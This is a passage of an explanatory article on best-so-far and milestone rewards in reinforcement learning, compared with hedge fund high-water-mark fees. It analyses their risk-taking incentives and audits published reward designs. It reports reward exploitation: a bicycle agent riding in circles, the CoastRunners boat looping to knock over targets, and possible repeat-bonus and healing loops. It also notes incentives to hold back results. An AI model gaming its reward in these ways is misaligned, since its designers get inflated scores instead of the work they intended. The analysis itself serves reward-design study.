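# Risk-taking incentives in best-so-far and high-water-mark rewards for reinforcement learning

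## What best-so-far rewards and high-water-mark fees are

A best-so-far reward scheme rewards a learning agent only for the amount by which a new score exceeds the record, its best earlier score. If the score falls, the agent loses no reward already earned, but it earns no more until the score passes the record again. Researchers use such rewards in reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which software learns by trial and error. Hedge funds, which invest money for institutions and wealthy people, have long paid their managers by a similar rule. The manager takes a share of profits only when the fund rises above its past peak, called its high-water mark. Economists have studied for more than twenty years how that fee changes the risks managers take.

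### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a learner called the agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated machine. At each step, the agent receives information about the environment's state and chooses an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Over many attempts, training adjusts the policy towards actions that brought more reward.

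*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), from the AI company OpenAI, turned 58 levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* video games into a test for such agents. The agent sees the screen and picks a combination of buttons about fifteen times a second. An episode is one attempt from the starting point. It ends when the character completes the level, loses a life or uses up 4,500 steps, which is about five minutes of play, and then the level restarts. Moving right earns reward and moving left loses it, so the running total always matches the distance from the start. Covering the whole level earns 9,000 points, plus up to 1,000 for speed.

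Chance plays a part in most environments, and the same policy can earn a different total each time. Training therefore aims at the expected total, the average over all the ways an episode might go. Usually it also discounts, which means that later rewards count for less. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, writes the value of following a policy π from a state s as

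$$V^{\pi}(s) = E[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots]$$

where $R_1$ is the reward on the first step, $R_2$ the reward on the second, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. For one of their algorithms Nichol and colleagues set γ to 0.99. At that setting a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value, and a reward 300 steps away for about 5%.

An agent that trains on this quantity is, in principle, risk-neutral. A certain 10 points and a coin toss between 0 and 20 have the same expected value, so it has no reason to prefer either. If it seeks or avoids risk, the cause should be how the reward converts results into points.

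### The trouble with paying for every gain

Many tasks offer a reward only at the end, and an agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the end. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Roughly half of each circle led towards the goal and earned reward, and the other half incurred no penalty.

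Klassen reduces the problem to a short line of positions with a goal at one end. The agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To help the agent learn faster, a designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses only 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it steps forward and back. With no discounting and no time limit, it can repeat this forever and earn more than it would by going to the goal. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, moving back and forth forever is worth about 51 points and going straight to the goal is worth a little over 100, so the agent should go to the goal. At 0.999, moving back and forth is worth about 500 points, far more than going to the goal. A flaw of this kind can therefore go unnoticed until somebody lengthens the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent can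 still earn reward.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a later, better-known case, in which an agent was trained on the boat racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. This is an example of reward exploitation, which means raising the measured score in a way that does not achieve what the designer wanted. DeepMind (2020) attributed the circling to a shaping reward that had changed which policy was best. As in the bicycle case, the agent could be rewarded more than once for the same progress.

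The bicycle and boat agents are old examples that each learned a single task, and a general remedy for faulty shaping has existed since the year after the bicycle paper. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known bugs in reward shaping to extra rewards that are not "potential-based". A potential is a number that the designer attaches to each state. The agent earns the difference when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses it when it moves back (with a small adjustment for discounting). In Klassen's example, a step back would then lose 4 points instead of 1, a trip forward and back would lose 2, and the agent would do best to ride to the goal. Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

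### Paying only for records

Penalizing retreat can also discourage an agent from taking a necessary detour. Sonic's distance reward penalizes moving backwards, but some levels require the player to do so for a long time. In one stretch of a level in the Labyrinth Zone, the character runs right, then has to turn left before finding the way on. Nichol and colleagues estimate that an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds, or 300 to 450 steps, to go left and win back the lost points before the total passes its earlier high. With γ at 0.99, when the agent has to turn round, the reward beyond the detour counts for between 5% and 1% of its undiscounted value, while the penalty for the first steps to the left counts almost in full.

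To address this, they trained the agents on a different reward, which pays only for increases in the furthest position reached during the current episode. Backtracking no longer reduces the agent's reward, and covering the same ground twice adds nothing to it. They report that the change gave a "sizable performance boost" to Rainbow, one of the learning algorithms they used. They also note that the agent still can't learn from the new reward when or how to turn back.

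A small example separates the three rules. Suppose a character runs from position 0 to 10, drops back to 4, returns to 10 and goes on to 15. In a second episode it stops for good after dropping back to 4. Ignoring discounting, the totals are:

| Reward rule | 0, 10, 4, 10, 15 | 0, 10, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay gains, charge losses | 15 | 4 |
| Pay gains, ignore losses | 21 | 10 |
| Pay only above the record | 15 | 10 |

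On the first path, the best-so-far reward gives the same amount as the rule that penalizes losses, and the 6 points for regaining old ground disappear. On the second path, it gives the same amount as the rule that led the bicycle to ride in circles. The best-so-far reward removes the points for recovery but still doesn't penalize the loss.

### Three relatives

Other schemes also pay for a best result and overlook what happens around it.

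A milestone reward is a fixed amount given the first time an agent reaches a listed stage, and the agent gets nothing for reaching that stage again. Ng and colleagues tested a small version in a grid world where the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. According to Klassen, the potential depended on how many of these subgoals the agent had completed, and each flag raised it by a fifth of the estimated number of steps to the goal. The agent cannot put a flag back, so it cannot receive the same increase twice. Designers like milestones, as they like shaping in general, because the agent gets some signal long before it can finish the task.

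*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) uses a closely related score for agents that work through text over many steps. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, it scores a branch of play by the largest fraction of goal conditions that held at any one point. An agent that meets a condition and later undoes it keeps the credit. This is similar to rewarding milestones, but if the agent meets one condition, undoes it and then meets another, separate milestone rewards would credit both, while the largest fraction would not rise for the second.

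When a user can make several attempts and keep only the best result, designers may score a policy by the best of k attempts. This objective is called max@k, or pass@k when each attempt is simply right or wrong. A program-writing model that solves a certain problem one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, so its pass@10 on that problem is 65%. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar idea to drug discovery, where an agent only has to find the best molecule and its total reward along the way doesn't matter. The paper's objective is the expected maximum reward within a single run, rather than across separate attempts. It produced state-of-the-art results on a molecule-generation task modelled on a real drug discovery pipeline.

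The last related method is the keep-if-better loop, in which an agent proposes a change, measures it, and keeps it only if the score beats the record. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the idea widely known in March 2026 with a system he named autoresearch. A coding agent edited the code that trains a small language model, ran a short experiment, and tried again. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports 700 experiments in two days and 20 improvements, which together made the training of a larger model 11% faster. Fewer than 3% of the experiments yielded an improvement, but that hardly matters when a failure uses only computing time. The agent in such a loop may never have been trained on the score it is trying to raise. In that case the record only filters the agent's proposals, and the idea of incentives applies less well than it does to an agent whose policy was shaped by the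 reward.

The schemes also differ in how a bad result affects the next try. Sonic has a carried-over score, meaning the character starts each step where the last one left it and must regain any lost ground before it can set a new record. Best-of-k scoring uses fresh attempts, which all start from the same point, so a bad attempt doesn't hurt the next one. A keep-if-better loop is closer to fresh attempts because after a failed proposal, the next one still builds on the best version.

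### The hedge fund contract

A hedge fund's high-water mark is also a carried-over score, measured in money. *Effort, Risk and Walkaway Under High Water Mark Contracts* (Chakraborty and Ray, 2008) describes the standard "2 and 20" contract. The manager receives a management fee of 2% of all assets, regardless of performance, and an incentive fee of 20% of profits above the high-water mark. The paper's appendix follows a fund through a gain, a loss, a partial recovery and a new peak, with the management fee set at zero for simplicity. The table below uses the same returns and treats each period as a year, but adds a management fee of 2% of the assets at the start of each year. This fee is deducted before the incentive fee is calculated. The fund starts at 100.

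| Year | Return before fees | Value before fees | Management fee | Incentive fee | Value after fees | High-water mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30% | 130.0 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 122.4 | 122.4 |
| 2 | −50% | 61.2 | 2.4 | 0 | 58.8 | 122.4 |
| 3 | +50% | 88.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 87.0 | 122.4 |
| 4 | +60% | 139.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 134.4 | 134.4 |

In the second year the fund loses half its value. The manager earns no incentive fee but keeps the 5.6 from the year before. In the third year the fund returns 50%, but the manager still earns no incentive fee because the fund remains far below its peak of 122.4. A contract that paid 20% of each year's profit, regardless of the earlier peak, would have paid about 5.6 for that partial recovery. In the fourth year the fund gains about 50 after the management fee, and the manager earns 20% of only the last 15, the part above the old peak.

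Average hedge fund fees have fallen below the traditional 2% management fee and 20% performance fee. HFR's *Hedge Fund Launches, Liquidations Rise to Begin Volatile 2026* (2026) reports averages of 1.32% and 15.78%, respectively, for the first quarter of the year. High-water marks remain common, and Drechsler, in *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks*, calls contracts with one the predominant form of pay for hedge fund managers.

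Drechsler also gives a reason for the mark that closely resembles the bicycle story. If the manager received even a tiny fraction of every positive return, the investor would soon have nothing left, because a fund's value constantly rises and falls, and the rises add up without limit. A fund that alternates between 100 and 101 over 250 trading days gains 1 on 125 of those days. A 20% fee on each gain would total 25, a quarter of the fund, in a year when the investor made no money. With a high-water mark, the investor never pays performance fees on more than the fund's largest cumulative gain.

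### What the rule leaves open

Designers of rewards and fund contracts thus adopted the same rule for the same problem. The rule prevents anyone from being rewarded twice for reaching the same level, but it does not penalize losses. Suppose an agent stands at its record of 10 and can either take a sure step of 1 or toss a coin that moves it up or down by 5. If losses count as much as gains, the toss is worth nothing on average and the sure step is better. Under a best-so-far reward, only the upward move counts, so the toss is worth 2.5 on average, compared with 1 for the sure step. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor page *Hedge Funds* similarly warns that a performance fee could lead a manager to take greater risks in the hope of a larger return.

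That sum covers only one step. With a carried-over score, an agent that falls to 5 has to climb back before it can earn again, and if enough of the episode remains, it may lose more reward to the delay than the gamble was worth. Each record also raises the score the agent must beat to earn more. If every new record earns the same fixed bonus, ten small improvements earn more than one large one, so an agent may do best to hold back a good result. A lucky measurement or a fault in the scoring program can set a record as easily as real progress can. Anyone who designs or audits such a reward has to work out when it will lead to gambling, holding back, or false records.

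Finance researchers have long studied parts of this problem, and their answers do not all agree. In Drechsler's model the manager is risk-neutral, yet the contract makes him act as if he disliked risk. As the fund sinks further below its high-water mark, he may steadily cut risk or steadily add it, depending on factors such as when investors close the fund, how fast they withdraw money, what he could earn elsewhere and how large the management fee is.

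Some of these have a rough equivalent for a learning agent. Losing a life in Sonic ends the episode and all further reward in it, much as investors end a manager's fees by closing a fund. But the level then restarts with the record back at zero, whereas a failed manager can't count on the same investors to let him start again. An agent also can't leave for another job, and it receives no management fee unless the designer adds one. The manager in the model works out the best response to his contract in advance, while an agent learns its policy from the rewards it happens to receive in training and may never find the optimal strategy. Because the comparison with finance is an analogy, a designer should test each result on learning agents before relying on it.

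## Writing down exactly what a scheme pays

The first step in an audit is to turn the description of a reward into a formula. The phrase "reward the agent for improving" fits all three rules in the Sonic example, yet no two of them gave the same rewards on both runs. The phrase doesn't specify which earlier score the agent has to beat or when that score resets.

### The formula and its sum

Write X for the score on the current step and M for the record before that step. A best-so-far scheme pays

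$$r = \max(X - M,\ 0)$$

and the record then becomes the larger of X and M. A hedge fund's incentive fee has the same form with a factor of 0.2 in front.

Each payment equals the rise in the record, so over a whole episode the intermediate records cancel out. If the record goes from 10 to 13, stays there for a step and then reaches 17, the payments are 3, 0 and 4. They add up to 7, the final record minus the starting one. Over T steps,

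$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T = M_T - M_0$$

The number of records along the way makes no difference to the total, and neither does the score at which the episode ends.

Discounting or a coding mistake can change this sum. At a discount factor of 0.95, a gain twenty steps away counts for 36% of its value, so an agent does better to add 1 to its record now than to add 2.5 twenty steps later. If the code mistakenly gives the whole score as reward at each new record, instead of the excess over the old one, raising the record from 10 to 11 in ten steps of 0.1 earns 105.5 points instead of 1.

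### Each step as a call option

A call option is a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something on a later date at a fixed price, called the strike price. Suppose an option on a share has a strike price of 100. If the share ends at 130, the holder buys at 100 and gains 30. If it ends at 60, the holder lets the contract lapse and loses only what the contract cost. On the final date, the option is worth the share price minus the strike price, or zero if that is negative. The best-so-far reward has the same formula, with the score as the share price and the record as the strike price.

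Options on volatile shares are worth more, because larger rises increase the payoff while larger falls don't reduce it. An investor pays more for these options. The agent gets a new option at every step with nothing deducted from its reward, and it can often choose how much its score varies.

The average payoff of such an option is the expected improvement: the average amount by which an uncertain score will exceed the record, counting shortfalls as zero. For a normally distributed score with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

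$$EI = (\mu - M)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - M}{\sigma}$$

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z, which equals the chance of beating the record.

Suppose the record is 10 and the agent has two possible actions. The safe one scores 10.2 for certain and earns 0.2. The risky one has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, so z is −0.5, Φ is 0.309 and φ is 0.352. Its expected improvement is −2 × 0.309 + 4 × 0.352, or about 0.79. The risky action scores 2.2 points less on average and fails to beat the record 69% of the time, but its expected reward is almost four times as large.

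The next table keeps the risky action's mean at 8 and changes only its spread.

| Standard deviation | Chance of a record | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.79 |
| 8 | 40% | 2.29 |

The risky action earns more than the safe one once its standard deviation exceeds about 2.1. If its standard deviation stays at 4, its mean could drop to 5, half the record, and it would still earn slightly more than 0.2.

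Real scores are often not normally distributed. Many have a ceiling, and some have rare but very large values. For such scores, an auditor can sample each action many times, compute max(X − M, 0) for each sample and average the results. This needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it takes many samples to include rare large values.

A milestone reward matches a different contract, the digital option, which pays a fixed sum if the price ends above the strike and nothing otherwise. This can reverse the ranking of the safe and risky actions. If the next stage is at 10.1 and is worth 1 point, the safe action earns the point every time and the risky one 30% of the time. If the stage is at 12, the safe action cannot reach it in one step, but the risky one does 16% of the time. Whether a gamble is worth taking therefore depends partly on how the stages are spaced.

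### Many steps

The one-step sum leaves out whatever happens next. For a carried-over score, the simplest many-step case is a driftless random walk, in which each step adds a random amount that averages zero. If the amounts are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the highest point that the walk reaches in T steps is on average about

$$0.80\,s\sqrt{T} - 0.58\,s$$

above the start. With s = 1 and T = 100, this comes to 7.4. An agent that makes sure progress of 0.07 a step gains 7.0 over the same 100 steps, so the best-so-far reward favours the aimless walk. A reward that also charged for losses would give the walk an average of 0 and the steady agent 7.0.

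The walk's average final position is its starting point, so it ends on average 7.4 below its own record. This drop doesn't matter if the designer saves the best design found along the way. But if the designer has to use the final state, such as the position of a robot or the value of a fund, the scheme has rewarded progress that was later lost.

In finance, a lookback option pays the difference between the highest price during its life and a fixed strike price. An undiscounted best-so-far reward, summed over the whole sequence, equals the same difference for the agent's score. Which of the two agents gets more reward depends on the horizon T, because the walk's total grows with the square root of T and the steady agent's grows with T itself. The steady agent is ahead after about 113 steps.

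### The record as part of the state

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of a state by adding the next reward to the average value of the states that may follow. Some researchers wanted agents to maximize the largest single reward in an episode instead of the total, so they replaced the addition with a maximum.

Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, trace this idea to a 2006 paper by Quah and Quek, whose derivation mistakenly swapped the maximum and the average. The drug-discovery paper *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* corrected the derivation, but a related problem remained. Its rule averages what follows and then takes the larger of that average and the next reward, while the objective requires taking the larger first and then averaging. The two give the same result when nothing is random. Otherwise, the rule can undervalue a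 gamble but never overvalues one.

Veviurko and colleagues give a two-step example in which only the largest reward of the episode counts. The first step always gives a reward of 6. In the second step, the agent chooses between one option that gives 12 or 0 with equal probability and another that gives 9 or 7 with equal probability.

| Second choice | Mean | Value under the older rule | True expected maximum |
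|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or 0 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 or 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When the maximum so far is 6, a draw of 0 leaves it at 6, so the first choice leads to a maximum of either 12 or 6, which averages 9. The older rule compares 6 with the mean of each choice and picks the wrong one.

If the agent had secured nothing, the second choice would be better, at 8 against 6. The two choices are equally good when the record is 4. The best action therefore depends on the record, even when everything else is the same.

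An agent that cannot see the record must treat the two situations alike. Suppose half of all episodes reach this choice with 6 secured and half with nothing. An agent that sees the record gambles only when it has the 6, and its maximum averages 8.5. Without seeing the record, it averages 7.5 if it always gambles and 8 if it never does. More training cannot close that gap unless the agent can work out the record from memory or something else it observes.

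The hidden record breaks the Markov property, the assumption that the current state and action contain everything needed to predict the next state and reward. Veviurko and colleagues restore it with an extra variable, y, that tracks the record. Each state then has a separate value for each level of y, equal to the expected value of max(y, G), where G is the largest discounted reward still to come. After each reward, the algorithm takes the larger of y and that reward and divides it by the discount factor to get the new y. Because of this division, later rewards must be larger to beat the record. At a discount factor of 0.95, a reward has to exceed about 10 to beat a 6 received ten steps earlier.

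The researchers then modified two standard algorithms, PPO and TD3, and tested them on a ball rolling through a maze. When they placed the intermediate rewards further apart, the ordinary versions tended to settle for one of those rewards, while the modified versions still reached the goal. In a maze that sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one, the modified TD3 learned the task, while TD3 with the older rule gave highly inconsistent results. The modified TD3 also learned to push and slide a puck to a target with a robot arm, which ordinary TD3 failed to do. All of these tests count how often the agent reached a goal. They are good evidence about learning from rare rewards but do not measure whether the agent took more risk.

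In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) change the state and the reward without changing the learning algorithm. They add the record to the state, reward the agent only for the excess over it, and prove that the expected total reward equals the expected maximum. When the score carries over from one step to the next, they instead track the gap between the record and the current score, which investors call the drawdown. If h is the gap and d is the change in score on the next step, the reward is max(0, d − h) and the new gap is max(0, h − d).

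On the Sonic path from the first section, the character moves by +10, −6, +6 and +5. The gaps before these moves are 0, 0, 6 and 0, and the rewards are 10, 0, 0 and 5. With this kind of reward, an agent that knows its current state and the gap doesn't also need to know the record.

Nägele and colleagues also computed how much worse an agent does when it can't see its earlier reward, using a two-step problem whose aim is to keep the lower of two rewards as high as possible. A method that used the first reward averaged −0.15, and an earlier method that ignored it averaged −0.5. On a larger task, simplifying diagrams of quantum processes, an agent with the best-so-far reward reached its best performance in about half as many training steps as an agent that also lost reward for setbacks. In episodes of many hundreds of steps, however, learning was slow at first, possibly because the reward was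 zero at almost every step.

The largest discounted reward and the discounted sum of best-so-far payments are different objectives. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 6 now and 9 ten steps later, again with a discount factor of 0.95. The later reward is worth 5.4 after discounting, so the largest discounted reward is 6. A best-so-far scheme pays 6 now and the improvement of 3 later, worth 7.8 in total. An auditor who finds "max reward" in a design document should check which of the two the code computes.

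### Published definitions compared

Wu, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Improvement Heuristics for Solving Routing Problems*, trained agents to shorten delivery routes and similar tours by small changes, such as swapping two stops. The reward is the fall in the shortest length found so far. The agent has to keep every change it makes, even one that lengthens the tour, and continue from there, but the program returns the best tour of the run. The state contains only the current tour, so the same change to the same tour can earn a reward in one run and nothing in another, and the agent can't tell which. The agent still outperformed earlier deep-learning methods, which shows that it can learn useful behaviour without seeing the shortest length so far, although it can't behave optimally. A later paper, *Scaling Combinatorial Optimization Neural Improvement Heuristics with Online Search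 and Adaptation* (2024), uses the same kind of reward and includes the best tour so far in the state.

In *Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Barrett, Clements and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest total weight. When the agent beats its best cut of the episode, its reward is the improvement divided by the number of points. It observes how far its current cut is below the best, how much the current and best divisions differ, and how many steps remain. A second term adds a small bonus for each new local optimum, a division that no single move can improve. Every link in their test networks has a whole-number weight, so the bonus equals the smallest possible reward for a new record. The full scheme therefore rewards exploration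 as well as records, and an audit needs to include both terms to show this.

Barrett and colleagues state that the reward is not Markovian unless the agent observes its distance from the best result so far. When they removed the extra observations, the agent performed worse than an earlier method that builds a solution one point at a time. But they also had to switch to a reward for signed changes, so the drop does not isolate the effect of hiding the best result. The agent's good results also don't show that the reward was essential, because *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (2024) found that simple versions of tabu search, a hand-written method that avoids undoing recent moves, matched or beat the agent on most types of network.

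In the Sonic experiments, the agent sees only the game screen, which does not show the furthest position it has reached. Nichol and colleagues used the best-so-far reward only for training. The benchmark scores agents by the original distance reward, so an agent that ends an episode far behind its furthest position loses points that it would keep under the training reward.

Minecraft's diamond task has clear milestones, because a player has to collect and craft a chain of items, from logs to an iron pickaxe, before mining a diamond. According to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents in that contest earned a reward the first time they obtained each item. The reward doubled from stage to stage, except that the diamond was worth four times the stage before it. The agents saw the game screen and the relevant items they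 were carrying, but these didn't fully show which rewards they had already earned, because a player who turns a log into planks no longer has the log.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) closed this gap in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Their agent, DreamerV3, earns 1 point for the first of each of 12 items in an episode, and it observes the largest number of each item it has held during the episode. They included these counts to show the agent which milestones it had passed. All ten of their agents found at least one diamond, although after 100 million steps an agent found one in only 0.4% of episodes. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes the next version, which learned the task from a fixed dataset without playing the game during training.

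Two other Minecraft designs change the rule. One design in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) rewards each needed item until the agent has enough of it, which helps when a later tool requires several of the same material. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), a model rates how well the video of play matches a written goal, and the agent receives a shaping reward only when that rating reaches a new maximum for the episode. The agent observes the game's pixels, which do not include the maximum.

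### Designs from 2025 and 2026

The record is easy to show to a language model, because a program can write it into the prompt. In *MaxCode*, Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) ask a model to speed up existing programs over several rounds. They borrow the extra variable from Veviurko and colleagues, giving the model the best speedup so far along with a second model's written critique of the latest attempt. Combined with an existing search method, this raised the median speedup on one set of graphics-processor programs from 2.49 to 3.17 times. Because the record and the critique were added together, we can't tell how much the record contributed. The weights of the model that writes the code also stay fixed, so it can respond to the record in its prompt but isn't trained by the reward.

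*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) describes a keep-if-better loop that stores no record score. In its single-program version, a language model proposes a new program, and the system measures the errors of the new and current programs on the same fresh batch of data. The reward is 1 minus the ratio of the new error to the old, so cutting the error from 1.0 to 0.8 gives a reward of 0.2. The system keeps the new program whenever the reward is positive. The system then tells the language model the sign and size of the reward and which program it kept. The reward is negative if the new program is worse, whereas a best-so-far reward would be zero.

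The expected improvement formula also appears in training for max@k. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) credits each answer with its average excess over the best of k − 1 other answers to the same question. If four answers score 3, 5, 5 and 9 and k is 4, the last answer receives 4 and the others receive nothing. The strike price is the best score among the other answers, and it disappears with the batch, so the agent has no earlier record to observe.

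The table sets out the schemes that pay for a record or a first achievement.

| Scheme | What earns reward | When the record resets | Does the agent observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichol and colleagues | Increase in furthest position | Each episode | No, only the screen |
| Wu and colleagues | Fall in shortest tour length | Each run | No, only the current tour |
| Barrett and colleagues | Rise in best cut, plus a bonus for new local optima | Each episode | Yes, as a gap |
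| *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* | First time each item is obtained, in rising amounts | Each episode | Partly, through items carried |
| Hafner and colleagues | First of each item, 1 point each | Each episode | Yes, as highest item counts |
| Ou and colleagues | Best speedup found | Each search | Yes, in the prompt |
| *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* | Relative cut in error against the current program | No stored score; fresh comparison each time | Receives the result of each comparison |

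### Rewards that only look like best-so-far rewards

Some recent schemes reward both first achievements and things an agent can do repeatedly. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an agent on a long role-playing game. The agent earns 2 points for each completed event, such as a battle against a trainer, and 0.005 for each new map position in an episode, so one event is worth 400 new positions. It is also rewarded whenever its creatures regain health. Restoring one creature from almost no health to full health earns nearly 2.5 points, more than an event, and the healing formula has no matching penalty for losing health. Taken alone, that term has the same flaw as the bicycle reward, because an agent could gain reward by getting hurt and healing again. *PokeRL* (2026), an agent for the same game, earns 1 point for moving to a new tile and 0.5 for a first visit to a position.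 The environment detects such events from the game's memory but does not pass the memory values directly to the policy.

*Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025) rewards an underwater vehicle when it has advanced since the previous step and does not penalize it for falling back. It adds bonuses for crossing the quarter, half and three-quarter marks. The bonus formula depends only on the positions before and after a step and does not limit each bonus to the first crossing. If the code implements the formula as written, the vehicle can cross the same mark repeatedly and receive the bonus each time.

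In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language models revise their answers after consulting one another. The reward is the average of the new score and the change in score since the last round, with drops counted as negative. On a right-or-wrong question, correcting an answer earns 1, keeping a correct one earns 0.5 and changing a correct one to a wrong one earns −0.5. The paper rejects rewarding the change alone because an agent that is right and stays right would earn nothing. A best-so-far reward has the same weakness, since an agent that has reached the top score can earn nothing more.

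Simple sign errors also occur. *Scaling Combinatorial Optimization Neural Improvement Heuristics with Online Search and Adaptation* prints its reward as the new best tour length minus the old one. This is negative whenever the tour gets shorter, even though, according to the text, the agent should be rewarded for improvement. Calculating the reward for a few invented scores will expose mistakes like this before training begins.

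## Working out whether the agent will gamble

Once the formula is written down, an auditor can work out how it will lead the agent to behave. On any single step, the formula favours gambling because the reward rises more with a gain than it falls with an equal loss. Economists call this kind of reward convex. But a loss can also reduce the agent's reward on later steps, so the agent may still play safe. Finance researchers have worked out when the lost future reward outweighs the immediate benefit of gambling. Their models differ mainly in how long the manager's job lasts and what can end it.

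### The fee's value at a fixed level of risk

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and Ross (1998), in *High Water Marks*, calculated what a performance fee is worth if the fund's risk never changes. The fund's value S moves at random with constant volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns). The manager makes no decisions and collects a fraction k of every rise in S above the high-water mark H. Investors withdraw money at a steady rate and take out everything if S falls to a set fraction of H.

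If losses never drive investors out, the present value of all future performance fees is

$$P = \frac{kH}{a(1+k) - 1}\left(\frac{S}{H}\right)^{a}$$

The fraction is the value of the fees when the fund is at its mark. The other factor is the present value of one dollar received when the fund next returns to its mark. The exponent a is greater than 1 and depends on volatility, interest, withdrawals and the regular fee. In the paper's typical cases, higher volatility lowers a, which makes the fees worth more at the mark and makes being below it less harmful.

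Take a fund worth 100 at its peak, with a 20% performance fee, a regular fee of 1.5%, and interest and withdrawals of 5% a year each. At a volatility of 15%, the future performance fees are worth 13.1. At 25% they are worth 18.6, so the manager would gain from more risk, as the comparison with options suggests. A longer version of the formula allows for investors who leave after losses:

| Investors leave when the fund falls to | Fee value at 15% volatility | Fee value at 25% volatility |
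|---|---|---|
| No set level | 13.1 | 18.6 |
| 50% of its peak | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| 80% of its peak | 5.0 | 4.4 |

In the last row, extra volatility lowers the value of the fees. The performance fee is still convex, but a more volatile fund is more likely to lose its investors before it reaches the next peak, which ends future fees. Goetzmann and colleagues note this exception for funds near the level at which investors leave.

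An auditor can run a similar test before training an agent by writing two fixed policies, one steady and one erratic, and comparing their total reward over whole episodes, using the real rules for when an episode ends. If the steady policy earns more, the reward does not favour that kind of risk. The test cannot show how an agent would vary its risk as its results improve or worsen, because neither policy responds to results.

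### One payment on a fixed date

Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, let the manager choose the risk. He trades continuously until a fixed date T and then receives a single payment:

$$\text{pay} = \alpha \max(X_T - B,\ 0) + K$$

Here X is the value of the fund, B is a benchmark it has to beat, α is the manager's share of the excess, and K is his fixed pay and other wealth. He dislikes risk because each extra dollar adds less to his satisfaction, or utility, than the one before. He cannot sell the option or offset it with private trades. If he could, according to the lecture slides *Managerial Risk Incentives*, he would choose as much volatility as possible to raise the option's price, and the problem would have no solution.

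Even a manager who dislikes risk may want to gamble under this contract. Suppose the benchmark is 100, his share is 20%, his fixed pay is 1, and his utility is the square root of his total pay. If the fund is certain to end at 150, he receives 11 and his utility is 3.32. A fair bet with the same average fund value would leave the fund at 245 with a 61% chance, and at nothing otherwise. He would receive about 30 or 1, and his average utility would be 3.74. He prefers the bet because his fixed pay protects him when the fund loses everything.

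The figure of 245 comes from the condition at the centre of the model. Write u(x) for his utility if the fund ends at x. The lowest successful result worth aiming for, x̂, satisfies

$$\frac{u(\hat{x}) - u(0)}{\hat{x}} = u'(\hat{x})$$

On a graph of u, a straight line from the point for an empty fund is tangent to the curve at x̂. The line lies above the curve between these two points, so for any certain result between them, some bet on the two endpoints is better. The manager therefore plans to finish either well above the benchmark or with nothing. As the fund's value approaches zero, the volatility he chooses goes to infinity.

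Carpenter also found that the option can make the manager more cautious. When the fund is doing well, he may choose less volatility than he would for his own money, and giving him more options makes him reduce it further. More options increase his exposure to the fund, so he makes the fund safer to compensate. This result depends on his dislike of risk. An agent that maximizes expected reward has no reason to compensate in this way, and doubling its whole reward leaves the ranking of its policies unchanged.

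### No fixed end date

A high-water-mark contract can pay many times, not just once. Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-water marks*, studied a manager with this contract and no fixed end date. He is risk-neutral and earns no management fee, and losses do not lead investors to close the fund. He divides the money between a safe asset that earns interest at rate r and a risky one with average return μ and volatility σ, and he can borrow to hold more of the risky asset. One might expect him to borrow without limit. Instead, he always puts the same finite fraction π of the fund into the risky asset:

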